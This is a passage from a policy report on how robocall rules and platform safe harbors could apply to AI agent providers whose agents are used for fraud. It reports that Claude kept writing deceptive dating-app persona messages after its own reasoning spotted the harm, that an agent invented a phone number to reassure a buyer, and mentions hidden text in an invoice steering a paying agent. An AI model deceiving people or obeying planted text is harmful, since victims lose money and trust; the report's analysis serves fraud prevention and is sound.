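This part of the regulation mostly does not cover agent providers. It applies to online platforms, which the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online services, defines as services that store what users post and make it public. An agent that sends private messages or pays an invoice does neither. An agent provider may also run a platform, but its liability would come from the platform.

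If the EU extended this arrangement to agent providers, it would suit some fraud committed through agents. A bank that traced several scams to one AI account could notify the provider, which would have to reimburse the bank for later refunds if it left the account open. The bank would first have to find out which provider to notify. The arrangement would be harder to apply to the RUSI invoice, because the invoice's sender has no account with the agent provider and the provider may learn about the hidden text only after the money has gone.

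## Robocall rules: signed calls, customer checks and removal from the network

A bank that wants to warn an agent provider about a fraud must first find out which provider to warn. American telephone companies have a similar problem with robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, because the caller can display a false number and the call may pass through several carriers before it reaches a phone. A carrier here means any company that handles calls, including thousands of small ones that work over the internet. Since 2019, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have required carriers to sign calls, check their customers and help trace suspicious calls. Carriers that do not cooperate can lose access to the network.

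### Why carriers let illegal calls through

A robocaller pays its carrier to place calls, and that carrier pays others to pass them on. The people who lose time or money are mostly other carriers' customers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, quotes Numeracle, a company that verifies callers, as telling the agency that the carriers where calls start are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The FCC itself believes that the prospect of new business deters some carriers from making even basic checks on the companies they deal with.

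Carriers also used to owe one another regulated per-minute charges. Some generated huge volumes of worthless calls mainly to collect these charges, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that opposes the FCC's plans for detailed customer checks. The FCC has abolished most of the charges and proposed ending the rest. But robocallers still pay their own carriers, so ICLE is too optimistic when it concludes that an illegal call now brings a carrier almost no revenue while exposing it to blocking and fines.

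The law also generally required telephone companies to complete the calls they received, and until 2017 the FCC allowed little blocking unless the customer had asked for it.

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, required carriers to authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks without adding a separate charge to consumers' bills. It directed the FCC to designate a single industry group to trace illegal calls, and it protected carriers from liability for reasonable mistakes in blocking calls. It also gave the FCC four years to pursue intentional robocall violations and spoofing (displaying a false number to deceive).

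The Act did not require carriers to repay victims. An American carrier that lets a fraudster open a phone line risks a fine, which goes to the Treasury. In Britain, by contrast, a bank may have to cover half of a victim's loss if it let the fraudster open an account.

### How a carrier signs a call

The signing system has the name STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. When a dentist's office calls a patient, it works like this:

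1. The office's carrier considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses one of three levels of attestation: A, B or C.
2. The carrier creates a short record that includes the number on display, the number called, the time and the level. It signs the record with a private digital key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Any carriers along the way pass the record on.
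4. The patient's carrier fetches the matching public key and checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
5. The patient's carrier combines the result with other information, such as how many calls the number has made that day. It then connects the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it.

To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved organizations. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions and can withdraw a carrier's right to a certificate. Signing works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment loses its signature.

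| Level | Does the carrier know its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The carrier issued the number to the customer |
| B | Yes | No | The customer got the number from another company |
| C | No | No | The call came from abroad through a gateway |

The levels don't cover what the caller says. A fraudster who rents a number under a plausible name can get an A, and the signature will correctly show that the number is his. A low level isn't evidence of fraud either. Convo, which relays calls for Deaf people through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that other carriers might then block them or mark them as spam.

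Resellers weaken the system because the carrier that signs a call may know only the reseller. The reseller may have sold the service to another reseller, so the caller can be several companies away from the carrier. Agent providers have the same problem with deployers.

### What an A is worth

According to Numeracle, 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A. Some of those signatures are accurate, since a call can be illegal even if it displays the caller's real number. The American Bankers Association and other groups looked at 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. But a B on a spoofed call may still be accurate, because a carrier that gives a B has not confirmed the number.

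The clearest evidence of bad signing comes from calls that display invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. Transaction Network Services, which screens calls for carriers, reported that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of such calls, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57 percent.

Honest calls usually carry an A, at least between large carriers. In its 2025 robocall report, TNS, as the company calls itself, found that the largest carriers signed 86 percent of the traffic between them. It put the share with an A at 95 percent, presumably of the signed calls, which would be about 80 percent of all calls. If that held for honest calls everywhere, and 100 of every 1,000 calls were illegal, the numbers would be:

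| | With an A | Without an A |
|---|---|---|
| Honest calls | 720 | 180 |
| Illegal calls | 48 | 52 |

About 6 percent of the calls with an A would be illegal, compared with 22 percent of the others. The signature helps a carrier judge a call but would be a poor basis for blocking calls on its own. A carrier that blocked every call without an A would stop more than three honest calls for each illegal one and still let 48 illegal calls through.

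Fraudsters have also found ways to get a better signature. TNS's report the following year cited SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and send calls through them. Each card can look to the mobile carrier like an ordinary customer with its own number.

### Customer checks, traceback and removal

The FCC requires the carrier where a call starts to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. Under a related rule, a company that accepts calls from other carriers must take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that they are not sending it a high volume of illegal traffic.

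When someone reports a suspicious call, the Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC designated under the TRACED Act, asks the carrier that delivered the call which company handed it over. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier where the call started, which can name its customer. A signature can shorten the search by identifying the carrier that signed the call. Carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

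Tracing illegal robocalls to their source helps only if someone then acts on the finding. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that traceback had repeatedly identified SK Teleco as a source of scam robocalls, yet other carriers kept accepting its traffic. David Frankel of ZipDX, a company that analyzes robocalls, calculated that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls in its data. Cutting off a few dozen carriers could therefore greatly reduce illegal calls, at least until their customers switched to others.

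The FCC can cut a carrier off from the phone network by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each carrier must file a certification about call signing and a plan for preventing illegal calls. Carriers may accept calls only from other carriers in the database, so a removed carrier can no longer get its customers' calls through. In November 2026 the FCC removed eight carriers that had ignored traceback requests, and gave the rest of the industry two days to stop accepting their calls.

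The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from the database since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The database still had 10,872 carriers in April 2026. A single order in August 2025 accounted for 1,203 of the removals, according to an FCC document quoted in *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (TCPAWorld, 2025). That order punished deficient filings, so the total is a better measure of paperwork failures than of how many scam operations the FCC stopped.

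Carriers that ignore the database risk fines. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed a $4.5 million penalty against Voxbeam for apparently bringing in foreign calls from a company not listed in the database. False filings have carried a base fine of $10,000 since February 5, 2026, according to Mondaq's *FCC Round Up for January 2026* (2026). The FCC can also give a company a chance to correct its entry before removing it. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) told 35 companies to fix their filings or explain why the agency should not remove them.

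### Lingo: a false signature on the Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote, according to the FCC (2024). The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the calls, which displayed someone else's number. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, signed 3,978 of them with an A-level attestation.

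Lingo had relied on a statement from its customer, a calling company, that the company had a verified connection with the numbers it used. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, saying Lingo had given the calls its highest attestation without making any effort to verify the information. Lingo agreed that August to pay $1 million, or about $250 per call, in a settlement with the FCC (2024).

Lingo also accepted much stricter rules than other carriers face, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). It must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. It may give a call an A-level attestation only when Lingo itself issued the number to the caller, and it may accept traffic only from carriers that have strong protections and respond to traceback requests.

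More identity checks might not have stopped these calls. The FCC identified Kramer and brought a separate case against him, and Lingo's customer was a real company. Lingo failed to check the customer's right to the number, but even if it had correctly given the calls a B, many would probably still have gone through, since plenty of legitimate businesses get a B. The false A made the calls look more trustworthy to other carriers, but it was only one reason they reached voters.

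### Telnyx: how much checking is enough?

In February 2024, someone using the name MarioCop opened two accounts with Telnyx, an internet telephone company, and made 1,797 calls. More than a dozen FCC employees and some of their relatives received calls from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team". A year later, the FCC proposed fining Telnyx $4,492,500, or $2,500 per call. The law firm Wiley's alert, *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), describes the case as the first enforcement action over alleged violations of the FCC's customer-check rules.

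Telnyx had collected names, email addresses, physical addresses and IP addresses (which show roughly where a computer is) but had not corroborated them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx, LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025). National Law Review's *Dumbest Scheme Ever* lists what a closer look would have found. The street address was a Sheraton hotel in Canada, and the customer had connected from Edinburgh. The email address ended in mariocop123.com, a domain with no known business, and the customer paid in Bitcoin. The FCC mentioned the Bitcoin but did not base its finding on it.

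Telnyx denies that it broke the rule. Telnyx (2025) argued that the FCC had long expected reasonable steps and had never demanded perfection. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Telnyx (2026) added that it had blocked the accounts within 17 hours of the first call and had itself reported the calls to the FCC. Devine, Bagg and Smith, lawyers who advise carriers, read the FCC's notice as a warning that carriers cannot take customers' details at face value and that blocking accounts quickly is no defense.

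Telnyx has a fair complaint about the wording. A duty to take "effective" measures could mean that a carrier breaks the rule whenever a fraudster gets through, which would amount to strict liability. Communications Daily's *Settlement Unlikely in Telnyx Robocall NAL* (2025) reported that many people in the industry said the case showed that the FCC needed to clarify the rule. The FCC later proposed a list of specific checks, which suggests that the old rule was unclear about what carriers had to do.

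But Telnyx might also have lost under an ordinary negligence standard. Looking up the address takes a minute, and a hotel in Canada and a connection from Scotland justified at least a phone call before the account went live. A more careful fraudster would have chosen a more plausible address. The FCC could not find out who had opened the accounts, even with subpoenas and Telnyx's cooperation.

As of February 2026, the FCC had not made a final decision in the Telnyx case. In June, the Supreme Court held that the FCC's way of imposing fines does not violate the right to a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The ruling removed one of Telnyx's defenses but did not settle how much checking the rule requires.

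Meanwhile, the accusation itself hurt Telnyx, which says that it lost many customers and substantial revenue and that the Industry Traceback Group suspended it at once. In *Following Telnyx's NAL Response, FCC Supports Reinstating Telnyx to the Industry Traceback* (Casem, 2025), the company's chief executive announced that the FCC had recommended its immediate return, although Telnyx's brief says the suspension lasted about a year. The FCC also listed Telnyx among "bad actors" in a document about other rules and refused to remove the reference. An agent provider that reported fraud among its own customers would want some assurance that it would not be treated the same way.

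### Fewer complaints, larger losses

YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These figures include legal calls, such as appointment reminders and school closing notices, so they are a poor measure of fraud. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* put illegal robocalls alone at billions a month in November 2026.

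Complaints have fallen much further. The Federal Trade Commission received about 3.4 million complaints about robocalls in fiscal year 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024. Yet reported losses from frauds that began with a phone call rose from about $692 million in 2021 to $948 million in 2024. Both trends could be real if fraudsters made fewer calls but took more from each victim. Some people may also have stopped reporting nuisance calls that their phones now label as spam.

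It is hard to say how much of the fall in complaints the TRACED Act caused. Carriers began signing calls on a large scale in 2021, the first year of these complaint and loss figures, but phone companies also improved their filters, and many fraudsters moved to text messages and social media. There was also no comparable group of Americans without the rules. The FCC says in *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) that it still receives more complaints about illegal calls than about anything else.

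### The rules the FCC proposed in 2026

In April 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and an alternate telephone number. High-volume callers would also have to state the purpose of their calls and the IP address the calls will come from. Carriers would check documents and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves. The FCC's list of warning signs includes untraceable payment, a newly created website and a virtual office address, and MarioCop would have matched several signs on the list.

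The FCC also proposed a standard base fine of $2,500 per illegal call for inadequate customer checks, which would give carriers a strong reason to stop a bad customer quickly. If Telnyx had stopped MarioCop after ten calls, a fine at that rate would have been $25,000. But the amount would also depend on luck, because equally careless carriers may have customers who make very different numbers of calls.

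In May the FCC proposed stricter checks between carriers. Before doing business with another carrier, a company would have to find out who owns it, what names it has used and whether the authorities have investigated it. The company would then have to verify this information, monitor the traffic and respond to signs of trouble. These checks should make it harder for the owners of a banned carrier to return under a new name. The FCC argues that they are more practical than equally strict checks on customers, because the United States has fewer than 11,000 carriers but 471 million telephone lines.

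The May proposals would also change who signs calls by requiring resellers that deal directly with callers to decide the level for those calls themselves. They would also bar carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections. In July, the FCC proposed further changes to its database in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In November, it adopted tighter conditions for internet telephone companies that want direct access to American phone numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

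### What honest callers pay

When a carrier blocks a legitimate call, someone may miss a job offer or a test result. Carriers use software to flag suspected robocalls based on signatures and calling patterns, so a clinic that calls 500 patients in a morning may look like a robocaller. False signatures make the software less accurate. ICLE adds that when one of a carrier's customers makes illegal calls, other carriers may label or block calls from that carrier's honest customers too.

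The TRACED Act required the FCC to give callers a free way to challenge mistaken blocking. That helps a business with a compliance department more than someone who makes one important call and doesn't realize it was blocked. Emergency calls have stronger protection, since carriers may not block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful.

Identity checks would exclude a different group of people. ICLE points to teenagers, foreign visitors and victims of domestic violence, who may lack identification or have good reason to withhold it. Someone applying for a first phone would also struggle to supply an alternate number. Each carrier would hold many identity documents, mostly from honest customers, because determined fraudsters would use stolen or invented identities.

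The proposed fine could make carriers more reluctant to accept such customers. Suppose a carrier would earn $20 a month from an applicant with incomplete papers, and one such applicant in a thousand would make 1,000 illegal calls. If the FCC fined the carrier $2,500 for each of those calls, the expected penalty would be $2,500 per applicant, and the carrier would do better to refuse all thousand. The same incentive led Hamdani's website host to remove too many lawful photographs.

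The FCC asked whether a carrier that completes a set list of checks should be safe from enforcement. This safe harbor would let carriers accept unusual customers with less fear of penalties. ICLE objects that a fixed list would show fraudsters what to forge. It prefers a flexible standard or, at most, a safe harbor that requires extra scrutiny only for risky customers and traffic. ICLE's approach seems better, since a teenager with one phone can do far less damage than a company with a thousand lines.

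Customer checks would cost small carriers more per customer because much of the cost is fixed. If the checks cost $60,000 a year, a rural carrier with 3,000 customers would spend $20 per customer, while a carrier with a million would spend 6 cents. The FCC tentatively expects the extra cost of the checks to be minimal because many carriers already check their customers, while ICLE expects it to be substantial.

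### Which parts would work for agents

Some agents already come under these rules because they make phone calls. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the main federal law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. An agent also needs a carrier to reach a phone, which must know its customer and sign the call. Telnyx sells both conversational AI tools and phone service, so one company may supply the agent and the line.

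Most other fraud through agents doesn't use the telephone network. The dating-app studio's personas wrote to people inside its own apps, and other agents may use email, WhatsApp or a marketplace. A phone company can refuse an unsigned call because every call has to come from another carrier, but there is no such checkpoint between AI companies and the people their agents contact. If a regulator removed an agent provider from a list, every email service and website would have to recognize that provider's agents in order to refuse them. Credentials for agents might help, but only where the receiving service required them.

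A robocaller who owns all his equipment still needs a carrier to connect him to other people's phones, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no agent provider that could cut him off. For fraud with downloaded models, the services that deliver the messages are therefore in a better position to act than anyone who supplies AI.

Traceback would be easier to adapt, but it would often not reach the agent provider. If a user of the bookkeeping app emailed false debt demands, the email service could identify the app and the app could identify the user, without anyone needing to ask which model wrote the emails. In the dating-app case, an app store could identify the publisher, but the publisher was the fraudster and had no reason to reveal that it used Claude. Phone carriers can trace calls past a dishonest customer because each carrier knows which company handed it the call. App stores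 could require publishers to name their AI suppliers, but a dishonest publisher might lie.

A 24-hour deadline to answer would be reasonable once an agent provider received a specific report. The provider would need logs and a secure way to confirm that the request was genuine. Otherwise a fraudster could pose as an investigator to obtain customers' details.

The duty to check other carriers may be the most useful part to copy, because resellers gave the dating-app studio its access to Claude. Each reseller could be required to identify its customers, disclose its owners and answer fraud reports, or lose access. As with carriers, checking a limited number of resellers would be cheaper and less intrusive than collecting identity documents from every user. But unlike phone resellers, AI resellers do not have to appear in a public database and can hide behind false accounts, so the provider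 would first have to find them through their traffic.

The penalties would need more changes. The FCC can remove a small carrier because its honest customers can move to another one. Shutting down a major agent provider over one fraudulent customer would disrupt millions of people, so the threat would not be credible. Fines per message would be just as impractical. At $2,500 each, the messages Claude wrote for the dating apps in two weeks would bring a $5.9 billion fine. A fine for each account a provider left open after a credible report would be easier to scale to the provider's own fault.

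Signatures would do less against fraud that targets an agent. Mail services already run a comparable check on whether a message came from the domain it displays. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's name can pass that check, just as a robocaller with a rented number can get an A-level attestation. An agent that pays invoices would still have to compare the sender and bank details with those it has on file.

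## Platform safe harbors: Section 230, copyright takedowns and the Digital Services Act

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects social media companies from liability for what other people publish on their services. A company that ignores a fraudulent advertisement therefore usually owes the victims nothing, whereas a US phone carrier that ignores fraud by its customers can lose its place on the network. US copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also protect social media companies, but only if they meet certain conditions. Whether an agent provider can claim similar protection depends largely on whether a message that an AI model composes counts as someone else's content.

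### One advertisement under three laws

Suppose a Facebook advertisement shows a real financial adviser's face beside a promise of 10 percent returns a week. A reader reports it on Monday, and Meta, which owns Facebook, leaves it up. On Friday a woman sends the advertiser $8,000.

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The advertiser wrote the ad, and deciding whether to remove it is part of publishing, so the woman generally can't sue Meta for leaving it up. Monday's report doesn't change this, because in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court rejected liability after notice, reasoning that it would give services a reason to remove anything that anyone complained about. Congress also wanted Section 230 to overturn a 1995 New York ruling that had discouraged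 companies from screening users' posts by treating the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it did so.

Section 512 of the US copyright act protects a host only if it promptly removes infringing copies that it learns about and has a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for them. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post by the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), explains the details. Courts have held that a host has to act only when it knows of specific infringements, since a duty to act on general awareness would force it to search. The woman can't use Section 512, because her claim is for fraud. But if the scammer copied the adviser's portrait without permission, the photographer could use it to demand removal. Meta therefore has a stronger legal reason to act for the photographer than for her.

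The DSA covers all illegal content, including fraud. A host loses its protection if it knows about specific illegal content and does not act quickly. Monday's report would count as knowledge if it was precise enough for a careful host to see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. The woman would still need a claim against Meta under her own country's law, because losing the protection does not by itself make a company liable.

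| | Section 230 | Section 512 | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most civil claims over other people's content | Copyright claims | Illegal content of any kind |
| After a specific report | Protection continues | Host must remove the copy promptly | Host must act quickly if the report shows illegality |
| Repeat offenders | No duty | Policy for closing accounts | Platforms must suspend users who often post clearly illegal content |
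| Searching for violations | No duty | No duty | No general duty, but very large platforms must reduce systemic risks |
| Identity checks | No duty | No duty | Marketplaces must identify traders |

The identity rule requires a marketplace to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment account details, and to make a reasonable effort to check them. It applies where consumers can buy from traders on the platform itself. It does not cover an advertisement that sends people to another website or an agent that emails strangers.

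### Meta in court and in Brussels

American victims have had the most success when they accused Meta of breaking its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta*, two Facebook users sued over fraudulent advertisements. According to Courthouse News, an appeals court agreed with Meta that Section 230 barred their claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but revived their contract claims. Meta had promised in its terms to "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct. The court reasoned that a duty based on such a promise is separate from Meta's role as a publisher.

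In September 2025 the trial judge found the promises clear enough to enforce, and Meta appealed. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), which several consumer groups joined, quotes Meta's argument that its wording is merely a "general monitoring policy". A judge of the same court agreed with Meta in another case, *Bouck v. Meta*. According to law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), that judge read Meta's terms as setting rules for users but only stating aspirations for Meta.

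Even if the *Calise* plaintiffs win, a company could avoid such claims by promising less. The theory also helps only people who have a contract with the company, so a deployer might be able to enforce an agent provider's promise to ban fraudsters, but a stranger who received the agent's messages could not.

Claims that don't rest on a platform's promise have mostly failed. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used financial professionals' likenesses in ads for pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares to the people they persuade. The professionals argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case in March 2026 because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's tools were neutral. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reported that a judge later called Meta's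 arguments against a suit by two impersonated professionals "very compelling". In June, another judge dismissed a suit against Meta over fraudsters' property listings, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

In Europe, the main pressure on Meta comes from a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission faults Meta for how it assessed and reduced this risk, so it does not have to prove that Meta knew about any particular ad. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers, make it easier to report scams and exchange warning signs with banks. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, or about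 $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. None of the fine would go to victims, though the EU's coming payment rules will let banks recover some refunds to victims from platforms that ignored a fraud report.

The Commission also wants "proactive" measures to detect scam ads, which is hard to reconcile with the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties. The Commission can reply that the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lets them choose how. The conflict is small for ads, because Meta already reviews them automatically before showing them. It would be much greater if the same approach led an AI company to read millions of private conversations.

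### How much does a company have to know?

Section 230 would matter less if companies were not liable for other people's wrongs in the first place. Two Supreme Court decisions, both written by Justice Clarence Thomas, show how much a company can know about its users' wrongdoing without being liable for it.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had done too little to remove it.

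The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a weaker link to the attack called for stronger proof of intent. According to Paul, Weiss (2023), the Court reasoned that the companies' only affirmative act was creating their platforms, and that their recommendation algorithms provided only passive aid. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal purposes. It left open claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

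The justices took their framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. Linda Hamilton lived with the burglar, kept his books and typed letters for the sale of his stolen goods. She was not at the break-in, but an appeals court held her liable for the death because her long and knowing help showed that she had joined in the enterprise. An AI agent can also keep books and write letters. An agent provider that knew this work served a crime would be in a position closer to Hamilton's than to Twitter's, but in most cases the provider won't know how the work is being used.

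Cox, the internet access provider in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), had much more specific knowledge. Record labels sent it more than 163,000 notices that tied copyright infringement to its subscribers' IP addresses. Cox had a 13-strike policy. Over two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, so failing to cut off known infringers did not make Cox liable. Ochoa objects that the majority relied on cases about products, such as the video recorder, whose maker has no further dealings with the buyer. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and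 can cut one off when it learns what that customer is doing. The objection applies equally to agent providers that run the model on their own servers.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but only because the labels had not proved that it intended to help specific infringements. They complained that the majority's rule made Section 512 obsolete. Congress had offered internet companies protection in exchange for a policy against repeat infringers, and a company that faces no liability has no reason to adopt one. Similarly, few agent providers would check customers or answer fraud reports to earn a safe harbor from lawsuits that they would win anyway.

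Neither decision governs ordinary fraud claims, which mostly arise under state law. A company that actually knows of a specific fraud and gives it substantial help can generally be liable for aiding and abetting. The Federal Trade Commission has separate theories of liability for companies that supply the means to deceive. If a bank sent a provider convincing evidence that an account was being used for fraud and the provider kept serving that account, a victim might well have a better claim than Sony had. Before such a report, the provider could argue that it knew only in general terms that some customers were criminals.

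### When software notices the fraud

*Bouck* raised the harder question of whether a company knows what is in ads that only its software has reviewed. Meta said that no employee had seen the investment ads because software had reviewed them. Judge Seeborg thought that "even a cursory look" would have aroused suspicion, and that Meta's choice to use software for the review did not let it plead ignorance. Goldman complains that the judge hardly considered when a machine "knows" something, although companies now scan a great deal of material without human involvement.

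Agents make this problem more common. In some of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued anyway. A victim could argue with some force that Anthropic therefore knew about the harm, since it designed the system and could search the reasoning for such passages. But across millions of messages, a model's reasoning will also contain many false suspicions. If every suspicion counted as the company's knowledge, providers would have reason to delete their models' reasoning or train the models to raise fewer suspicions.

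A better rule would treat a model's fraud flag as a reason to investigate and count only what the investigation finds as knowledge. Under a related DSA provision, a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Agent providers would need similar assurance before they looked harder for fraud.

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that somebody else provided. It defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two companies can therefore be responsible for the same text. Courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Adding the false statement that makes an ad fraudulent would be a material contribution, but correcting the ad's spelling would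 not.

American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* sets out the arguments for and against applying Section 230 to AI models. A developer can argue that it supplies a neutral tool, because the output comes from other people's training data and the user's prompt. This is persuasive when a scammer dictates a lie and asks for a translation. The opposing argument is that a generative model has a creative function because it generates wording that nobody supplied. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*, but his remark does not bind any court.

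*Bouck* is the clearest test of the question so far. Investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images in the ads that deceived them. In March 2026 Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true, because the language was "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had inspired it. He let the claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

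Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz had already seen how such a tool can add to a deception. To test Meta's controls, he submitted an ad asking whether people wanted to earn 10 percent a week, an implausible return. Meta's software offered ten variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from a "proven system", a claim Horwitz had not made. He declined the variants. Meta still ran his original ad, and he told the people who responded that it was a test.

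Judge Seeborg nonetheless dismissed *Bouck* in June because a federal law bars most class actions that use state law to sue over false statements about certain securities. The investors' claim fell under that law because they argued that Meta had helped write the ads. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason, and Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the investors' losses in those cases at nearly $30 million. The securities law would not stop a suit over a romance scam or a fake invoice, so the March ruling may matter more to AI companies than the investors' loss suggests. But that ruling is one trial judge's decision on unproven allegations.

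Applied to agents, the test would probably produce different answers for different tasks.

| What the agent does | Source of the falsehood | Protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a fake invoice the user wrote | User | Likely |
| Translates a user's lie | User | Arguable |
| Writes thousands of messages as a persona the user described | User and model | Doubtful if courts follow *Bouck* |
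| Invents a phone number to reassure a buyer | Model | Unlikely |
| Pays a false invoice | Outsider | Depends on the duty the provider broke |

The invented phone number comes from Squire's marketplace experiment. In the dating-app case, the studio told Claude to hide that it was software, but Claude wrote the replies that hid it. A provider would argue that the customer supplied the unlawful part. A victim would answer that the replies deceived her and that she never saw the prompt.

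An agent that pays a false invoice acts on content that someone else wrote. If its user sues because it paid the wrong account, her claim concerns careless handling of her money, and the provider published nothing to her. If she argues that the provider should have filtered planted text out of incoming email, her claim looks more like one for failing to screen other people's content. In *Calise*, the court asked where the duty came from. A duty to follow the user's payment instructions does not depend on the provider being a publisher, so Section 230 should not defeat a claim that the provider breached that duty.

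Section 512 and the DSA fit agents no better. They protect hosts from liability for material that users provide or store on the service, and a model's new message is neither a user's upload nor a copy of one. They might protect the provider for documents a customer uploads, but not for what the agent writes from those documents.

Courts and legislatures have started to reject the idea that software itself is responsible for the harm it causes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about fares, although the airline had called the chatbot a separate legal entity. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court allowed discrimination claims against a company that supplied software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Since January 2026, a California law,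 AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a claim, so a fraud victim in California must still show that the provider owed her a duty or knowingly helped the fraud.

Congress could settle the Section 230 question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing Section 230 protection from claims over generative AI, but another senator blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a vote that December. Meanwhile, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss AI cases early under Section 230. Even a provider that expects to win usually has to hand over internal documents once a case survives dismissal.

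### Lawful material that disappears

Supporters of broad protection argue that companies facing liability will remove too much content. The Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* (2023) describes a brief that made this argument in *Taamneh* on behalf of seven free-expression groups. The best evidence on how notice rules work comes from copyright.

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all automated and sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2 percent of the sample, equivalent to about 4.5 million requests in the full set, the link plainly did not lead to the work that the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4 percent raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the sender had identified the material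 poorly or the use might have been lawful.

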